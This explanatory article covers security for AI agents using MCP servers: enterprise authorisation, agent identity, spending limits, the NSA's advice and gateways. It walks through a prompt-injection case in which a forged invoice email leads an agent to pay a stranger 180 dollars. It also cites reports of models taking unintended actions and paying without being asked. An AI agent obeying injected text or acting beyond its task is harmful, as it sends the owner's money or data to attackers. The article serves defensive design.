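In a company with 500 employees and ten MCP servers, ordinary OAuth could require 5,000 approvals. Each employee decides which programs get access, and the security team has no overview. Enterprise-managed authorisation moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to their work applications. This extension to MCP became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS, which sells login software.

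It works in four steps:

1. An employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider.
2. The client asks the identity provider for access to a particular MCP server. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and role, then signs a short-lived grant.
3. The client presents the grant to the authorization server for that MCP server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.
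4. The client calls the MCP server with this token, as usual.

The employee sees no consent page. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement, this also prevents people from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and the VS Code editor support it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase support it on their servers. A gateway can also perform the exchange for the servers behind it, as an example from the Agentic AI Foundation shows.

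*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines a grant that names the employee, the client and the one authorization server that may accept it. Nobody may reuse the grant at a further hop. The draft recommends it only for clients that can prove their identity, which excludes applications that run entirely in the browser.

Central control makes access easier to revoke, but revocation may not take effect immediately. In the draft's examples, which are not requirements, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token lasts 86,400 seconds (one day). A company that blocks a dismissed employee at the identity provider should therefore check how long tokens already issued will remain valid.

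A less obvious drawback of the extension is that it can connect agents to more servers than employees need. When employees had to connect each server themselves, many connected only the two or three they needed. If an administrator enables all ten for everyone, each agent can reach more private data and has more places to read hostile text. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks across servers succeeded more often when more servers were connected. Administrators should therefore enable servers by role, and hosts should load only the ones a task requires.

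### An identity for the agent

Under most of these arrangements, the payment server still receives only the owner's name and the name of the AI application, which do not show whether the owner clicked a button or an agent acted alone, or which of several agents acted. If each agent has its own identity, the log can record both the owner and the agent, and the firm can switch off one misbehaving agent without locking out the owner.

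The standards for identifying an agent that acts for a user are unfinished. The draft by Parecki and colleagues defines a grant with an optional field for whoever is acting on the user's behalf, but leaves the rules for checking that field to later extensions. They warn that a client could combine a valid token for the user with an unrelated token for an agent, and so claim more authority for the agent than anyone gave it. They also point out that the client's identity isn't enough to identify the agent, since one application can run many agents.

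A firm can create an ordinary separate account for an agent today. It then has to avoid the confused deputy in the strict sense, where an employee uses the agent's account to see everyone's salaries. A safe system allows a call only if three sets of permissions all contain it:

allowed calls = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

The first two sets change rarely, so an administrator can maintain them. The third changes with every request, and most systems leave it out. Without it, an agent with permission to pay invoices can pay one when its owner asked only for a summary.

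### What an intruder gets from each component

Every alternative to a key in a file moves trust somewhere else.

| Component | What it can read | What an intruder who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behind a broker | Its task, the tools' descriptions and the replies | Request any call that the rules allow, but not copy the key |
| Broker | The stored keys and all traffic it forwards | Copy the keys and use them until somebody replaces them |
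| Gateway | Callers' identities, tool arguments and replies | Approve or alter any call, and read private data in replies |
| Authorization server that exchanges tokens | The tokens it receives and the access each program requests, but not the calls themselves | Issue tokens for every service that trusts it |
| Identity provider | Who logs in and which servers they connect, but not the calls themselves | Act as any employee at every server that accepts its grants |
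| MCP server | Its own calls and its credential for the service behind it | Use that credential as far as its permissions reach |

An agent routinely reads text written by strangers, while an identity provider processes messages in a fixed format and specialists usually maintain it. Moving keys from the agent to a broker such as an identity provider is therefore normally worthwhile, even though a successful attack on the broker would do more damage.

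### What a thief could spend

Suppose the payment server's operator had carelessly placed the payment company's API key in the browser, and a malicious script copied it. Assume that:

- the firm's account holds 60,000 dollars and receives another 1,000 dollars a day
- the payment company sets no lower spending limit
- the firm notices the theft and cancels the key after 30 days
- nobody can reverse the payments.

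The thief can take at most

60,000 + (30 × 1,000) = 90,000 dollars

Thirty days is a reasonable assumption, given how long the exposed keys in Demir and colleagues' study stayed public. A thief who emptied the account on the first day would probably be noticed sooner, but would already have taken $60,000.

The operator can keep the API key outside the browser and store only a limited permission there, one that expires after five minutes, works only at the payment server and covers 200 dollars in total. A thief who copies the permission can then take at most 200 dollars, however long the firm takes to notice.

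This result depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the limit applied to each payment instead of the total, a thief who made one payment a second could take

300 × 200 = 60,000 dollars

within the five minutes, which is everything in the account. The payment server also has to subtract each amount before it pays. Otherwise, two requests for 200 dollars that arrive together might both pass the check. And if the page can obtain a new permission every five minutes without asking anyone, a script that stays there for an eight-hour day can collect 96 of them, worth 19,200 dollars. The firm therefore needs a daily limit too, or the owner's approval for each new permission.

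OAuth's usual scopes are short labels such as `repo:read`, which are too coarse to specify a sum of money. The grant in enterprise-managed authorisation can also carry structured details, which could include an amount and a recipient. The payment server would still have to interpret and enforce those details.

The narrow permission does not stop prompt injection. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a 180-dollar invoice for paper, and a stranger has emailed a forged invoice with a different account number. The agent reads the forgery and requests a payment to that account. The permission is one minute old, the audience is correct and the amount is below 200 dollars, so the payment server sends the stranger 180 dollars even though nobody has stolen a credential. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped this payment, as long as the account numbers on it did not come from the same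 email.

### What the NSA recommends

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published advice for organisations that use MCP. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Most of the advice therefore concerns what an organisation has to build around MCP:

| Measure | What the NSA recommends | What MCP provides |
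|---|---|---|
| Trust zones | Separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and don't let a privileged component accept data from a less trusted one unchecked | A separate client for each server, but no fixed rule about which data may pass between them through the host |
| Sandboxing | Use the operating system's controls to deny each tool the files and networks it doesn't need | Advice to sandbox local servers |
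| Outbound filtering | Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods | Advice on blocking internal addresses, but no proxy |
| Signed messages with expiry | Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time and protection against replay | Encryption of the connection, when the operator uses HTTPS |
| Logs | Record every tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result | Basic guidance that leaves the details to developers |

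The NSA cites the November 2025 specification, so a few of its criticisms are out of date. For example, it objects that the protocol does not tie a session to an identity, but the July revision removed sessions. Its criticism that authorisation is optional still applies.

Outbound filtering and sandboxing probably give a small organisation the most protection for its effort, because they work with any server and need no change to MCP. A filter that allowed the repository server to contact only the code-hosting service would block most direct routes for sending out stolen data. It would not have stopped the theft through GitHub, because the agent wrote the data into a public pull request on GitHub itself, which the filter would have allowed.

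Signed messages are harder to introduce because MCP defines no format for them. The client and the server must both support the same addition, which a firm that uses other companies' products cannot arrange alone. A signature shows which program sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not why the program sent it. The client would therefore sign the payment to the stranger like any other payment.

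The advice on logs, taken literally, conflicts with OWASP's first entry. A tool call's exact arguments sometimes contain passwords or tokens, and a log that records them becomes another store of secrets. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing credentials, cookies and signed URLs before writing the log. The tool's name, the caller, the recipient and the amount are usually enough to reconstruct a bad payment.

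The NSA also recommends that organisations regularly scan their own networks for MCP servers. Such a scan might have found the forgotten internal server that let anyone query a customer database.

### Three objections to gateways

The first objection to gateways and brokers is that they collect many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 it disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored there, and advised them to replace their credentials.

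Scattering secrets makes them harder to count without making them safer. GitGuardian studied data from 6,943 machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud campaign, which probably also exposed Trust Wallet's secrets. The machines held 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, or about nine copies of each on average. After a theft, a firm with a broker knows which keys to replace and can replace them in one place. It can also limit the damage from a theft by storing short-lived tokens where services offer them and by running separate brokers for payments and routine work.

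The second objection is that a gateway is a single point of failure. If it stops, all the agents stop too, and someone will be tempted to bypass it temporarily. Running several copies helps with breakdowns but not with a bad rule that reaches every copy at once. No payments should go out while the gateway is down. A firm might reasonably allow direct access to public documentation search during a failure, since no credential is involved.

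The third and most serious objection is that a gateway can inspect every argument in a call, such as a payment of 180 dollars to an account, without being able to determine whether the owner intended it. Some gateways use a second model to check this, but that model processes the same hostile text and can make the same mistake. The NSA also warns that proxies designed for MCP are still maturing and advises caution with sensitive data.

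A gateway can limit payments without understanding them, because the arguments of the tool calls show a new recipient, an unusual amount or a tenth payment in an hour. Such rules work much less well for text, where a leak can look like an ordinary reply. In Kenney and colleagues' rough scoring, a broker lowered the risk from prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the risk from a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, but the smaller reduction for excessive rights makes sense, because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it permits.

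### Limits that don't depend on the cause

A payment server may receive a bad request because a stranger's email misled the model, a thief copied a token, a developer made a mistake or the owner mistyped an amount. Sometimes the model does more than anyone asked. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models took unintended actions on real websites.

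All these requests can look the same to the server. A filter for hostile text may catch the first but will miss the others. A limit of 200 dollars a day applies whatever the cause, even one nobody has thought of yet, because the server can refuse a request without working out what went wrong. Better models make bad calls rarer, but the limit is what caps the loss from each one that still occurs.

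A limit has this advantage only if the agent cannot change or bypass it. The limit will also block legitimate payments. If the firm has to pay a 900-dollar repair bill, the agent's request will fail and the owner will have to approve the payment separately. If that happens every day, the owner will raise the limit until it no longer protects much, so it is better to base the limit on the firm's actual payments. A firm whose routine invoices rarely exceed 150 dollars can set a limit of 200, while one that regularly pays 5,000 would be better off allowing that amount only for suppliers it already knows.
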